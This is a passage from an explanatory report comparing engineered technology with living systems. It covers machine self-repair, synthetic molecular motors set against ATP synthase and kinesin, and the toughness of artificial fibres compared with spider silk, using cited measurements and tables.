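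A gait that works briefly may not keep working. In *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, Kim (2026) simulated a six-legged robot that had to start each attempt from wherever the last one left it. Kim's method, which predicts how each gait will perform over a longer period, reduced the rate of very poor final gaits by 28 percentage points compared with a method inspired by Cully's. But the robot still walked poorly after losing all or part of a leg.

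### Which repairs remain out of reach

Engineers often have little reason to make a machine heal itself. A mechanic can replace a worn part with a new one at full strength, whereas healed skin stays weaker than uninjured skin. Designers can also add spare systems, such as a second engine that keeps an airliner flying if the other fails. Many engineering materials outlast tissue even without repair. A steel bolt can hold for decades, while a heart replaces most of its protein every month to keep working.

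Airliners show how well outside maintenance can work. About every two years, an airliner spends one to four weeks on the ground for a check that takes up to 6,000 hours of labor. Every 6 to 12 years, mechanics overhaul it almost completely. A self-healing material is worth using only if it improves on this system in some way. According to an assessment quoted in Flight Safety Australia, most current versions restore only part of the original strength, and adoption will depend on their weight, complexity, maintenance needs and regulatory approval.

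The size of the gap also depends on the animal. Salamanders can regrow a lost leg, but people cannot and need an artificial one, so on this task machines fall short of salamanders but not of people. Self-repair is most useful in machines that no mechanic can reach, such as distant spacecraft, but organisms can still repair themselves in ways that no machine has matched.

One ability that engineered technology still has not matched is making repair materials from raw supplies. White's liquids and the strips in the composite come from chemical plants, and a robot built from Truss Links can add a new part only if someone has already manufactured it. A planarian makes new tissue from its food. When food is scarce, it shrinks while keeping its proportions, and its size can vary up to fifty-fold.

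Machines also cannot rebuild a complicated shape. White's gel can fill a hole because the surrounding plastic gives it edges to cling to, but the patch is solid plastic without channels, so no healing liquid would reach a small hole made later in the middle of a large patch. A salamander's new leg contains bone, muscle, nerves and blood vessels in the right arrangement, and the animal can regrow the leg if it loses it again.

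Locating damage is a smaller problem, at least for a single repair. A capsule needs no sensor because the crack breaks it open and releases its liquid there. The composite that healed 1,000 times has no such trigger, and Turicek and colleagues acknowledge that a real structure would need sensors to turn on the heaters before a crack became dangerous. Heating every part on a schedule would remove the need to find cracks, much as the body replaces proteins even when it is uninjured. But a bad crack that formed in a wing the day after a quarterly repair would go unrepaired for three months.

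## How do synthetic molecular motors compare with ATP synthase and kinesin?

Cells use ATP for growth and repair, and ATP synthase, a rotary motor about 10 nanometres across, makes roughly 95% of it. Other molecular motors use ATP to haul cargo through cells and contract muscles. A good industrial electric motor turns more than 90% of its electricity into motion, but a motor the size of a protein has to work while water molecules constantly knock its parts in random directions. Chemists have been making motors that work under these conditions since 1999. Some now beat natural motors on one measure, but none matches a natural motor's combination of speed, force and efficiency.

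### How ATP synthase works

ATP synthase consists of two motors on one shaft. The first, Fo, sits in a membrane and turns when protons flow through it. The second, F1, sticks out of the membrane and makes ATP when the shaft turns inside it.

The cell uses energy from food to pump protons across the membrane, and they flow back through Fo. Fo contains a ring of identical proteins, each with an acidic site that can hold one proton. A fixed protein beside the ring has two half-channels, one open to each side of the membrane. A proton enters the first half-channel and neutralizes a site on the ring. The neutral site can then move into the oily interior of the membrane, which repels charged sites, so the ring turns. This brings another site to the second half-channel, where it releases its proton on the far side, as *Molecular Regulation of the Mitochondrial F1Fo-ATPsynthase* explains. Simulations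 in *Mechanism of proton-powered c-ring rotation in a mitochondrial ATP synthase* (Blanc and Hummer, 2024) suggest that strong electrical forces between particular parts of the proteins keep the ring turning in one direction.

The ring turns the shaft, which is lopsided. Around the shaft is a stationary cylinder of six proteins with three catalytic sites, and the turning shaft pushes each site through open, semi-closed and closed shapes, according to *Molecular and Supramolecular Structure of the Mitochondrial Oxidative Phosphorylation System*. ADP and phosphate enter a site and combine into ATP as it closes around them, and the ATP leaves when the site opens. Each full turn releases three ATP, one every third of a turn. In animals the shaft turns about 100 times per second, according to *Bioenergetic cost of making an adenosine triphosphate molecule in animal mitochondria* (2010), so each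 motor makes about 300 ATP per second.

The number of proteins in the ring determines how many protons ATP synthase needs to make each ATP. Mammals have a ring of eight, so eight protons produce three ATP, or 8/3 protons per ATP. The voltage across the membrane and the difference in proton concentration drive the flow, and together they amount to about 190 millivolts. A mole of protons crossing that difference releases 18.3 kilojoules, so the 8/3 moles needed to make a mole of ATP supply about 49 kilojoules.

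*Energetics and Ecological Implications of Bacterial Electron Transport Chains* uses an estimate of 47 kilojoules per mole for the energy needed to make ATP in *E. coli*. This is well above the 30 kilojoules that ATP releases under standard conditions, because cells keep far more ATP relative to its breakdown products than there would be at equilibrium. If mammals need the same energy to make ATP, their ATP synthase captures 96% of the protons' energy. The remaining 2 kilojoules per mole are less than the thermal energy, about 2.5 kilojoules per mole. But a 5% error in either the protons' energy or the energy needed to make ATP could more than double this margin or eliminate it, so the calculation shows only that the motor works close to the point where the two energies balance.

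A ring of seven proteins would supply 43 kilojoules, which is too little, so the motor would run backward and break down ATP. *Energetics and Ecological Implications* calculates a minimum of 7.6 proteins and notes that the smallest ring found in nature has eight. It concludes that evolution has probably gone as far as it can. That seems to overrate *E. coli*, which has a ring of ten and, by the same figures, captures only 76% of the energy.

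Larger rings have the advantage of making ATP from a weaker flow of protons. To supply this much energy per ATP, a ring of eight needs at least 183 millivolts, whereas a ring of 15, the largest in this family of enzymes, needs only 97. The gear ratio may also be less exact than the structure implies. Spinach chloroplasts have a ring of 14 and should need 4.7 protons per ATP, but experiments reviewed in *Engineering of ATP synthase for enhancement of proton-to-ATP ratio* found about four.

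### What "nearly 100% efficient" means

Biologists often describe ATP synthase as nearly 100% efficient. The claim comes from experiments on F1 alone. Without Fo to drive it, F1 runs in reverse, breaking down ATP to turn the shaft.

In *Nonequilibrium energetics of a single F1-ATPase molecule* (2010), Toyabe, Okamoto and colleagues fixed single F1 molecules to glass and attached a pair of plastic beads to each shaft. They used a rotating electric field to push against the beads with a known torque. They added the work the motor did against this torque to the heat the beads gave off as they moved through the water. The total was about 75 piconewton-nanometres per ATP, almost exactly the free energy available.

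There is a case for counting heat as output, because the motor had already delivered that energy to the beads, and a better attachment could have put it to use. But most people would not call it useful work. In one run, the opposing torque slowed the motor from about 5 turns per second to 2.6. The motor then did 37 piconewton-nanometres of work against the torque per ATP, about half the total, and the rest went to drag on the beads.

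*Thermodynamic efficiency and mechanochemical coupling of F1-ATPase* (2011) reports that the most work F1 can do in a third of a turn nearly equals the free energy of one ATP. To get close to this maximum, the experimenter has to increase the opposing torque until the motor almost stops. At the maximum, the load balances the energy supplied by ATP, and F1 produces no power. A motor needs some imbalance to move in one direction, and the energy in that imbalance becomes heat.

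It is still uncertain how quickly the losses grow with speed. Toyabe and Muneyuki (2012), in *Single molecule thermodynamics of ATP synthesis by F1-ATPase*, forced the shaft to turn in the direction that makes ATP. Drag on the beads grew with speed, but F1 itself wasted almost nothing even at 50 turns per second, while the complete enzyme from the same bacterium turns only 3 or 4 times per second at room temperature. Toyabe and Muneyuki's result depends on the assumption that little heat passes between the beads and the shaft. Mishima, Gupta and Nakayama (2025), in *Efficiently driving F1 molecular motor in experiment by suppressing nonequilibrium variation*, point out that the work needed equals the energy stored in ATP only if the shaft turns infinitely slowly, and is greater at any real speed.

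Matar and Fahimi (2025), in *Rotational Dynamics of ATP Synthase*, calculated the losses for the complete enzyme, including friction, leaking protons and the bending of its parts. They estimate that 75–83% of the protons' energy ends up in ATP, and that friction inside F1 is the largest loss. Toyabe and Muneyuki found almost no such friction, so the two studies disagree about where the energy goes. An efficiency between 75% and 96% seems a fair summary for a motor that is producing ATP.

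*Nonequilibrium Theory for Molecular Machine Design* (2026) finds that isolated F1 also falls far short of the best possible ratio of net progress to total steps, because it takes many backward steps.

### Kinesin

Kinesin carries cargo along stiff protein filaments called microtubules. Diffusion is too slow for this in a large cell, because the time it takes grows with the square of the distance, and a human nerve cell can be a metre long. Kinesin's two heads step along the filament in turn. It covers about 800 nanometres per second and falls off after about a micrometre, according to *An Overview of Contrasting Experimental Results on Dynamics of Kinesin-1 Molecular Motors*. Each step is 8 nanometres long and uses one ATP, so kinesin takes about 100 steps per second and about 125 before it falls off.

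Researchers measure kinesin's force by holding a bead in a focused laser beam while the motor pulls on it. Ariga (2024), in *Nonthermal fluctuations accelerate biomolecular motors*, reports that kinesin stops advancing against 6 or 7 piconewtons. Eight nanometres against 6 piconewtons is 48 piconewton-nanometres of work, about half of the 100 that one ATP supplies in a cell. (ATP supplied less in the F1 experiments because its concentration relative to its breakdown products was different.)

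Kinesin does not reach this 50% in practice. When a load stops its progress, kinesin keeps stepping forward and back and using ATP, so its actual efficiency at that point is zero. *Information-driven stepping in dimeric transport motors* (2026) describes a theoretical two-headed motor that loses no fuel in this way and reaches 100% efficiency at the load that stops it. Ariga's group found that when real kinesin pulled a bead through liquid, up to 80% of the energy did not reach the load.

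Ariga suspects that kinesin works better inside a living cell, where other motors constantly shake its surroundings. To test this, Ariga's group added random forces to a steady backward pull on kinesin. The shaking made kinesin faster, especially under heavy loads, because its stepping rate depends exponentially on force. If a push forward doubles the rate and an equal push backward halves it, the average is 1.25 times the original rate, even though the pushes cancel out. But the cell has to use energy to produce the shaking, so faster kinesin may not reduce the cell's total ATP use.

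Other definitions of efficiency give very different figures. *Energy Conversion, Fluctuation Suppression, and Information Transfer* (2026) cites a calculation that kinesin turns 12% of its fuel's energy into work under cell conditions. The same calculation gives 28% when the measure also takes into account how steadily the motor moves, and another study gives 70–90% when the measure includes the information passing between motor and cargo. To compare kinesin with an engineered motor, I would use the work or the energy delivered to the load, which gives kinesin an efficiency of roughly 10–20%.

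### Direction from random motion

A molecular motor cannot coast, because water stops it almost immediately. Its parts move mostly by random jostling. At equilibrium, every movement is as likely as its reverse, so no arrangement of gears or teeth can produce steady motion in one direction without a source of energy.

A Brownian ratchet uses energy to let random movements through in one direction and block them in the other. One way to do this is to change the barriers on either side of the moving part. For example, light or an electric field can lower the barrier on the right, so the part tends to wander right. If the original barriers then return, the part is trapped one place further on, and the process can repeat.

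Another way is to make the fuel's reaction depend on where the part is. Chemists call the result kinetic asymmetry, and kinesin is an example. *Using Catalysis to Drive Chemistry Away from Equilibrium* describes a model in which each kinesin head holds onto the filament except when it contains ADP. The motor walks forward if the rear head tends to break down its ATP and let go first, and the loose head tends to release its ADP and grab the filament once random drifting has carried it ahead.

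Fuel alone is not enough. A motor whose fuel reacts equally fast in every position will use up the fuel and go nowhere.

### Rotors driven by light and chemical fuel

Ben Feringa's group built a light-driven rotor in 1999. A double bond joins the two halves of the molecule and normally keeps them from rotating relative to each other. Light briefly loosens the bond, and one half swings around into a strained position. Random thermal motion then carries it past a bulky part of the other half into a more relaxed position, from which it is unlikely to return. A second round of light and thermal motion completes the turn.

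By 2015 another design could turn about a thousand times per second in sunlight, ten times as fast as ATP synthase. Feringa's group has since developed a new generation of sunlight-driven rotors, according to Spider's Web's *Maszyna wielkości kilku atomów. Sztuczne silniczki są mniejsze niż wirusy* (2026). But a freely turning rotor pushes against almost nothing, whereas ATP synthase makes three ATP per turn. Light is also a more energetic fuel, since one photon of green light carries about 400 piconewton-nanometres, roughly five times the energy in an ATP.

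Natural motors, apart from those driven by protons or other ions, mostly run by speeding up the breakdown of a fuel. According to *Structural Influence of the Chemical Fueling System*, most small synthetic motors instead need light, a chemist to carry out a series of reactions for each cycle, or repeated changes in conditions such as acidity.

In 2016, David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester made a motor that runs continuously on chemical fuel. A small ring travels around a larger one, and bulky chemical groups attach to the larger ring as barriers. These groups attach faster when the small ring is out of the way, so they tend to close the path behind it and leave the path ahead open.

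In 2022 the group made a much simpler rotor, with two halves joined by a single bond. Each half carries an acid group, and the two groups normally cannot pass each other. A carbodiimide fuel temporarily links them, which lets them pass, and water then breaks the link. Both the fuel and a helper molecule come in left- and right-handed forms, and each reacts faster with one of the rotor's two mirror-image positions, which gives the rotation a direction.

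In *Transducing chemical energy through catalysis by an artificial molecular motor*, Wang, Borsley and colleagues (2025) built a version of this rotor into a soft gel, where it links the polymer chains. As the rotors turned, they twisted the chains around one another, and the gel lost about 30% of its volume over seven days. Fuel of the opposite handedness turned the rotors the other way, so the chains untwisted and the gel expanded before shrinking again. A fuel with no handedness reacted just as readily but did not shrink the gel, as the theory of kinetic asymmetry predicts.

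The gel eventually stopped shrinking even though its rotors were still using fuel, because the twisted chains resisted as strongly as the rotors could twist them. Kinesin stalls in the same way. Myosin, the motor in muscle, makes a large change of shape called a power stroke, and biologists disagree about whether a motor needs one to produce force. The gel's rotors have no power stroke, so a motor can do work without one.

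Each rotor made about five turns in seven days and used about 25 molecules of fuel. ATP synthase makes five turns in a twentieth of a second, so it is about 12 million times faster. The rotors slowed down as the gel tightened, which makes the comparison a little unfair, but most of the difference is due to chemistry rather than load. *A Catalysis-Driven Dual Molecular Motor* (Wang, Olivieri and colleagues, 2025) describes a double rotor that runs 90 times faster than the 2022 design did under its original conditions. A 90-fold gain would still leave the gel's rotors more than 100,000 times slower than ATP synthase.

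The rotors also waste fuel. The gel needed about five molecules of fuel per turn, when ideally it would need one. *It Takes Two to Make a Thing Go Right* (2026) notes that all synthetic motors so far have this kind of loose connection between fuel and motion, whereas many natural motors move a fixed distance for each molecule of fuel.

### Motors made from DNA and protein

Larger synthetic motors use biological materials. In *A DNA origami rotary ratchet motor*, Pumm, Engelen and colleagues (2022) folded DNA into a pedestal, a triangular platform and an arm 550 nanometres long. Three obstacles on the platform hold the arm in one of six resting positions. An electric field switches back and forth along a fixed line at five cycles per second. The field alone would only swing the arm to and fro, but the obstacles make rotation easier in one direction than the other, so the arm goes around.

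The fastest arms made 250 turns per minute, or about four per second. The motor produced up to 10 piconewton-nanometres of torque, compared with about 50 for ATP synthase, and it could wind up a tiny DNA spring. Its peak power equalled the energy released by breaking down 2.5 ATP per second. ATP synthase stores energy about a hundred times as fast when it makes 300 ATP per second.

Only 32% of the motors turned steadily when the field was on, and about equal numbers turned in each direction, because they had landed on the glass at random angles. They also depend on electrodes in the surrounding liquid. Rothfischer, Vogt and colleagues (2024), in *From Brownian to Deterministic Motor Movement in a DNA-Based Molecular Rotor*, found that a similar rotor works as a Brownian motor in a weak field but as an ordinary electric motor in a strong one.

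Another design is a gold nanoparticle that moves along a surface. DNA strands on the particle stick to matching RNA strands on the surface. An enzyme called RNase H cuts any RNA that has paired with DNA. This frees the particle and destroys the RNA behind it, so the particle tends to move on to fresh RNA. Earlier versions moved at 2 or 3 nanometres per second. *Single-particle tracking, kinetic simulation, and rational engineering* (Iino and Harashima, 2026) reports 30 nanometres per second and runs of 3 micrometres, which is comparable to chitinase, a natural motor protein. Part of the gain came from a DNA sequence that pairs with RNA 3.8 times as fast, according to Japan's science agency, JST.

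The nanoparticle travels three times as far as a single kinesin but moves about 27 times more slowly. It also uses up its track and can wander across the surface. Iino and Harashima are trying to keep it on a straight rail and are still working out its force and efficiency.

Tumbleweed, which Australian researchers announced in 2026, is built more like kinesin. It has three protein feet that bind to different DNA sequences, and it takes 16-nanometre steps along a DNA track. None of its protein modules is a motor by itself. Xinhua's *Scientists in Australia reveal first artificial protein motor capable of directional movement* (2026) gives its speed as about 1 nanometre per second and its range as about 100 nanometres, or six steps. Researchers have to change the surrounding chemicals to make it step.

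Other motors from 2026 need less intervention. *A tunable autonomous RNA-fueled micro-engine* describes a hinged DNA device that folds when a strand of RNA links its two arms and springs open when RNase H cuts the strand. *How to Make Molecules Move* reports that a University of Ulm team made a molecular system that uses chemical fuel to follow a set path without outside control. In *Molecular Electronics* (2026), Oberdorf describes a single molecule that rotates when an electric current passes through it.

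### Which measures synthetic motors now match

In the table, a dash means that the measure does not apply or that no figure is available. The two natural motors come first.

| Motor | Speed | Force or torque | Efficiency | Run length | Energy source | Borrowed biological parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATP synthase | 100 turns/s | About 50 pN·nm | 75–96% | – | Proton flow | Natural motor |
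| Kinesin | 800 nm/s | 6–7 pN | 10–20% with a load | 1 μm | ATP | Natural motor |
| Sunlight-driven rotor (2015) | About 1,000 turns/s | – | – | – | Light | No |
| Rotor in gel (2025) | 5 turns in 7 days | Enough to shrink a gel by 30% | – | – | Carbodiimide | No |
| DNA-origami rotor (2022) | Up to 4 turns/s | Up to 10 pN·nm | – | – | Electric field | Yes (DNA) |
| DNA-nanoparticle walker (2025) | 30 nm/s | – | – | 3 μm | RNA | Yes (DNA and an enzyme) |
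| Tumbleweed (2026) | 1 nm/s | – | – | 0.1 μm | Chemical changes made by researchers | Yes (proteins and DNA) |

Synthetic motors outperform biological ones in speed without a load and in run length, and the DNA-origami rotor's torque is within a factor of five of ATP synthase's. Synthetic motors can also be far simpler. Each rotor in the gel has only 17 non-hydrogen atoms and weighs about 1/2,000 as much as myosin.

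Wholly synthetic motors fall furthest short of ATP synthase and kinesin. The light-driven rotor is fast but does little work. The chemically driven rotor can do work, but it is about seven orders of magnitude slower than ATP synthase. Motors that use biological components come closer, though the nanoparticle walker relies on an evolved enzyme to use its fuel, and the DNA-origami rotor does not use chemical fuel at all.

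It is hard to say how large the gap in energy use is, because the table's efficiency column is empty. The gap with kinesin may turn out to be modest, since kinesin wastes most of its fuel. ATP synthase is much harder to match, because it is efficient at 100 turns per second and uses its rotation to make fuel for other machines. Pumm and colleagues suggest using a DNA motor to drive a chemical reaction uphill in the same way, but none of the synthetic motors in the table can yet do this.

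## Has any manufactured fibre matched spider silk?

Spider silk keeps its properties after it leaves the animal, so engineers can test a thread to breaking point in the same machine they use for Kevlar or steel wire. In 2003, a group in Texas made a carbon nanotube fibre that absorbed more than three times as much energy per gram as the best silk then known, so the popular claim that silk is tougher than anything people can make has been untrue since then. But researchers still cannot take silk protein dissolved in water and spin it at room temperature into a thread as good as the spider's.

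### Strength, stretch and toughness

A testing machine pulls on a fibre until it breaks, measuring stress and strain. Stress is the force divided by the fibre's cross-sectional area, and strain is the added length as a percentage of the original length. The stress at the breaking point is the fibre's strength, and the strain there is its maximum stretch. The area under the curve of stress against strain is the fibre's toughness, the energy it absorbs per unit volume before breaking.

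Kevlar, the synthetic fibre in many bulletproof vests, breaks at 3.6 gigapascals (GPa) after stretching by only 2.7%. Its stress-strain curve is nearly a straight line, so the energy it absorbs before breaking is roughly half of 3.6 GPa times 0.027, or about 49 megajoules per cubic metre. Dragline silk, which spiders use as a lifeline and for the frames of their webs, breaks at 1.1 GPa but stretches by 27%. The same calculation gives 149 megajoules, close to the published figure of 160. Silk is less than a third as strong as Kevlar, but it absorbs about three times as much energy because it stretches ten times as far.

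Silk has a density of 1.3 grams per cubic centimetre, so 160 megajoules per cubic metre is about 120 joules per gram. The strengths, stretches and toughnesses per volume below, except the bark spider's, come from a table in Van Nimmen, Gellynck and colleagues (2005), *Modeling of the Stress-Strain Behavior of Egg Sac Silk*.

| Material | Strength (GPa) | Stretch at break | Toughness (MJ/m³) | Toughness (J/g) |
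|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragline silk, garden spider | 1.1 | 27% | 160 | 120 |
| Dragline silk, Darwin's bark spider | 1.0 | 68% | 354 | 270 |
| Kevlar 49 | 3.6 | 2.7% | 50 | 35 |
| Carbon fiber | 4 | 1.3% | 25 | 14 |
| High-tensile steel | 1.5 | 0.8% | 6 | 0.8 |
| Synthetic rubber | 0.05 | 850% | 100 | About 100 |

Toughness alone is a poor guide to a fiber's usefulness, as rubber's place in the table shows. Rubber absorbs twice as much energy as Kevlar, but only by stretching to more than nine times its original length, and it breaks under a small load. Silk is unusual because it is both strong and stretchy.

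Darwin's bark spider builds webs of up to 2.8 square metres over rivers in Madagascar and anchors them with threads as long as 25 metres. Agnarsson, Kuntner and Blackledge (2010), in *Bioprospecting Finds the Toughest Biological Material*, predicted from these webs that the silk would be exceptional. Silk that they pulled from restrained spiders had an average toughness of 354 megajoules per cubic metre, and the best sample reached 520. This silk stretched by 68%, while silk taken from the webs stretched by about 39%. A later study, *Darwin's bark spider shares a spidroin repertoire with Caerostris extrusa*, found a maximum stretch of about 50% but confirmed that the silk is roughly twice as tough as that of a related species.

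The toughness of other spiders' silk varies widely. Agnarsson and colleagues list 40 earlier measurements, which range from 10 to 230 megajoules per cubic metre and average 107. Several tarantula silks are less tough than Kevlar.

The comparison with Kevlar is also less certain than it looks. Agnarsson and colleagues calculated that bark spider silk is more than ten times as tough, using 33 megajoules per cubic metre for Kevlar. But 33 is probably Kevlar's toughness in joules per gram. With the table's figure of 50 megajoules per cubic metre, the silk is seven times as tough. *The “Egg of Columbus” for Making the World's Toughest Fibres* gives Kevlar about 80 joules per gram, which would make the silk three to four times as tough.

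Some of the uncertainty comes from how thin the silk is. A dragline is a few thousandths of a millimetre thick, and a 10% error in its diameter changes the calculated toughness by about 20%. Van Nimmen and colleagues could not test all their threads because many were too fine, and the weakest are probably missing from the results.

### How a spider spins silk

Dragline silk consists mainly of long proteins called spidroins, in which two kinds of segment alternate. Runs of the amino acid alanine stack into tiny crystals, and segments rich in another amino acid, glycine, form a tangled matrix around them. Under load, the tangled chains absorb a lot of energy as they uncoil, while the crystals keep them from slipping apart. *Metastable dimeric intermediate drives native-like spidroin fibrillogenesis, while dehydration promotes cross-β transition* describes the alignment of the crystals along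 the thread as one of the main reasons for silk's toughness. Kevlar has similar crystalline regions but no soft matrix, so it is stiff and strong but barely stretches.

The spider stores its spidroins in a gland as a concentrated solution in water. To make a thread, it draws the solution through a duct that gradually becomes narrower and more acidic. The acid makes the proteins link at their ends, and a change in the dissolved salts helps them clump. The flow through the narrowing duct stretches the chains and aligns them, which helps the crystals form. Water leaves the protein, and a solid thread comes out.

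A spider makes silk at its body temperature from the insects it eats, whereas manufacturers spin Kevlar from a solution in hot concentrated sulfuric acid.

Biologists do not yet fully understand how liquid silk turns solid. San Diego State University's *Scientists uncover molecular trigger* (2026) reports a finding about this change that the chemist Greg Holland called the “missing link” between the two stages.

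### Fibers made from spider proteins

Farming spiders is impractical because they produce silk slowly and eat one another. Most researchers therefore put the genes for spidroins, the proteins in spider silk, into bacteria, but bacteria have difficulty making such repetitive proteins. According to *Crosslinking, salt-induced aging, and secondary structure formation in Peptide-containing coacervates*, alanine and glycine make up more than 60% of a spidroin, and most cells have too little of the RNA that delivers these amino acids to the ribosome.

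In 2010 a group led by Xiao-Xia Xia engineered *E. coli* to make more of the RNA that carries glycine, which allowed the bacteria to produce a spidroin of 285 kilodaltons, about the size of a natural one. *Recombinant Spider Silk* describes the resulting fiber as similar to natural dragline in strength and stretch, but *Spider Silk‐Inspired Artificial Fibers* gives its strength as 0.51 GPa and its stretch as 15%, both only about half of the garden spider's figures.

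Bowen, Dai and colleagues got better results with a longer protein, a 556-kilodalton spidroin, in *Recombinant Spidroins Fully Replicate Primary Mechanical Properties of Natural Spider Silk*. Longer chains overlap more, which makes them harder to pull apart. The fibre broke at 1.03 GPa after stretching by 18%, and its toughness was 114 ± 51 megajoules per cubic metre. That is almost the same as the 111 megajoules Agnarsson and colleagues list for one golden orb-weaver species. The title's claim is therefore fair for that species, though the fibre has only a third of the bark spider's average toughness.

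Artificial spinning also tends to produce too few crystals, according to Washington University in St. Louis. In 2021 Fuzhong Zhang's group there, which had made the 556-kilodalton protein, replaced the alanine segments with pieces of amyloid, a type of protein that readily forms crystals. The best of these hybrid fibres had a strength of about 1 GPa and a toughness of about 160 megajoules per cubic metre, level with ordinary dragline silk.

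Long spidroins dissolve poorly in water, so researchers usually spin them from strong organic solvents. Shorter versions, called mini-spidroins, can come closer to the spider's own method. Schmuck, Greco and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Mini-Spidroin Repeat Region on the Mechanical Properties*, designed 16 of them and could spin more than half by squirting them into acidic water. But they note that even the strongest fibers from all-water spinning seldom exceed 25% of natural silk's strength. Arndt, Greco and colleagues (2022), in *Engineered Spider Silk Proteins for Biomimetic Spinning of Fibers*, had matched the toughness of dragline silk with mini-spidroins, but a weaker fiber can reach that toughness only by stretching further.

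The same trade-off appears in one of the best results of 2026. *A Mini‐Spidroin Forms High‐Performance Artificial Spider Silk via Edge‐Cysteine–Locked β‐Sheet Assembly* describes a protein of just 33 kilodaltons. Sulfur-containing amino acids at the ends of its crystal-forming segments bond to one another and stop the chains from slipping. The fibre's toughness is 182 megajoules per cubic metre, more than the garden spider's, but its strength is only 0.53 GPa, so it must stretch by at least 34% to absorb that much energy.

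The most impressive protein fibres have come from silkworms. In 2023 a Chinese team led by Junpeng Mi gave silkworms a spider silk gene, and their silk reached a tensile strength of 1.3 GPa and a toughness of 319 megajoules per cubic metre. It is tougher than any of the 40 earlier silks in the bark spider study and only 10% less tough than the bark spider's average. The headline of Popular Science's *Spider silk stronger than Kevlar spun by an unlikely source* is wrong, since the silk is about six times as tough as Kevlar but only about a third as strong. According to the article, it is also difficult to add the surface layer that protects natural silk from sunlight and humidity when spinning silk artificially.

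Silkworms already have glands that spin fibre from protein dissolved in water, which is the hardest part of the process to engineer. They are also easier to farm than spiders. Jacobsen (2026) describes a warehouse in Michigan where 10,000 modified silkworms spin a fibre close to spider silk.

Commercial production without animals has taken longer than its promoters hoped. Fortune's *From spiders a material to rival Kevlar* (2013) reported that other developers tried to copy the spider's spinning action, while the Japanese company Spiber used “a totally artificial process”. Spiber later supplied protein fibers for clothing, which does not need record toughness. *Biomimetic and Bioinspired Materials*, a 2026 review, still places typical fibers from engineered spider proteins below natural silk, with strengths of 0.5 to 1.2 GPa and stretches of 10–25%.

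### Fibers made from carbon nanotubes

Carbon nanotubes are tiny cylinders of carbon atoms. A single tube is far stronger than silk or Kevlar, but a useful fiber needs huge numbers of them, and they tend to slide past one another. The Texas group used this sliding to absorb energy. *Continuous carbon nanotube composite fibers* (Dalton, Collins and colleagues, 2003) describes how the group injected nanotubes suspended in soapy water into a flowing solution of polyvinyl alcohol, a common synthetic polymer. The mixture set into a rubbery gel, which they washed in acetone, dried and wound onto spools. The finished fiber was 60% nanotubes and 40% polymer.

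A nanotube fibre had a strength of 1.8 GPa and absorbed more than 600 joules per gram, compared with 165 for the best silk known at the time. Bark spider silk has since narrowed the gap, but its record sample absorbed only about 400 joules per gram. The fibre's developers routinely made reels several hundred metres long.

Most of the nanotube fiber's advantage comes from stretching further. Up to a stretch of 30%, where the silk breaks, the two fibers absorb about the same energy. The nanotube fiber keeps stretching, and *Multiscale deformations lead to high toughness and circularly polarized emission* reports that fibers of this kind break at stretches between 104% and 430%. That would be fine for a rope that has to stop a falling load gently, but it would be a serious problem in a bulletproof vest, because a fiber that doubles in length lets the bullet travel a long way before stopping.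 Dalton and colleagues acknowledged that designers would have to reduce this stretch or allow for it, and that the fiber would have to stay tough at very high speeds.

Other groups have obtained similar results, so the original toughness figure was not a fluke. Philippe Poulin's group in France reached 870 joules per gram with nanotubes and the same polymer, and in 2012 a team led by Min Kyoon Shin reached 970 by adding graphene, flat sheets of carbon one atom thick.

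Scaling up has been harder. The Texas fibre came out at about a metre per minute, so a 300-metre reel took five hours. The nanotubes cost $500 per gram, which added up to $300,000 per kilogram of finished fibre. Prices have fallen since then, but the cheaper multi-walled nanotubes the French group tried produced weaker, less tough fibres. None of these fibres has become a common industrial material.

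A newer yarn avoids the excessive stretch. In *Super‐Toughness Carbon Nanotube Yarns by Bio‐Inspired Nano‐Coiling Engineering* (2024), Cho, Lee and colleagues pulled a web of nanotubes from the furnace where they grew and passed it through water. The yarn shrank as it left the water, and some of its bundles folded into tiny coils that can unwind under load, a little like the tangled chains in silk. Ten samples absorbed an average of 250 joules per gram, about twice as much as ordinary dragline, while stretching by 12.5%. By weight, the yarn was also about as strong as Kevlar.

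However, a round yarn with the reported width of 32 micrometres and mass of 0.156 grams per kilometre would have a density of only 0.19 grams per cubic centimetre, several times too low for tightly packed nanotubes. The yarn may simply have been flat, but if the group underestimated its mass, the reported toughness per gram is too high by the same factor.

Sample length matters too, because a longer fibre is more likely to contain a serious flaw. Physics World's *Nanotube fibres toughen up* reports on another nanotube fibre that was stronger than any other known material, but only in some samples less than 2 millimetres long. Its average strength was similar to Kevlar's. The bark spider tests used 16-millimetre samples, and the spider uses the same type of silk in threads up to 25 metres long.

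Engineers can also increase toughness without changing the material. *The "Egg of Columbus"* describes a fibre with a loop held by a sliding knot. Under load, the spare length slips through the knot, and friction absorbs energy long before the fibre is close to breaking. A toughness record can therefore depend as much on the fibre's structure as on its chemistry.

### What spiders can still do better

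Silk's combination of strength and stretch is harder to match than its toughness, but manufactured fibers have now come close to that too. *Spider Silk‐Inspired Artificial Fibers* describes one made by twisting strips of film that contained polyvinyl alcohol, calcium minerals and alginate, a substance from seaweed. It broke at 0.95 GPa after stretching by 80%, and absorbed 296 joules per gram. All three figures are close to those for silk pulled from the bark spider. The table compares this fiber with the other leading ones, and assumes that those made of protein have the same density as silk.

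| Fiber | Strength (GPa) | Stretch at break | Toughness (J/g) | Borrowed biological parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556-kilodalton spidroin (2018) | 1.03 | 18% | 88 | Yes (protein made by bacteria) |
| Amyloid hybrid (2021) | About 1 | – | 124 | Yes (protein made by bacteria) |
| Silkworm with spider gene (2023) | 1.3 | – | 245 | Redesigned organism |
| Mini-spidroin (2026) | 0.53 | At least 34% | 140 | Yes (engineered protein) |
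| Alginate, mineral and polymer | 0.95 | 80% | 296 | Partly (alginate) |
| Nanotubes and polymer (2003) | 1.8 | Over 100% | Over 600 | No |
| Coiled nanotube yarn (2024) | Similar to Kevlar by weight | 12.5% | 250 | No |

The largest remaining gap is in how the fibres are made. A spider turns flies into thread inside its body, without a furnace or toxic solvents. The synthetic nanotube fibres can also be spun from water, but the nanotubes must first be grown in a furnace. Rao, in *How researchers leveled up worm silk to be tougher than a spider’s*, describes a way to dissolve silkworm silk and spin it again into a fibre that outperforms spider silk. The method starts with silk that an animal has already made, and the solvent is too expensive and toxic for mass production.

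Engineers have had little commercial reason to copy spider silk exactly, since Kevlar is good enough for most of the uses they had in mind. When they do use spider proteins, they are limited more by how they spin the fibre than by which proteins it contains. Mi's silkworms made one of the toughest protein fibres yet using a spinning gland that evolved in moths.

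## Can designed catalysts match natural enzymes?

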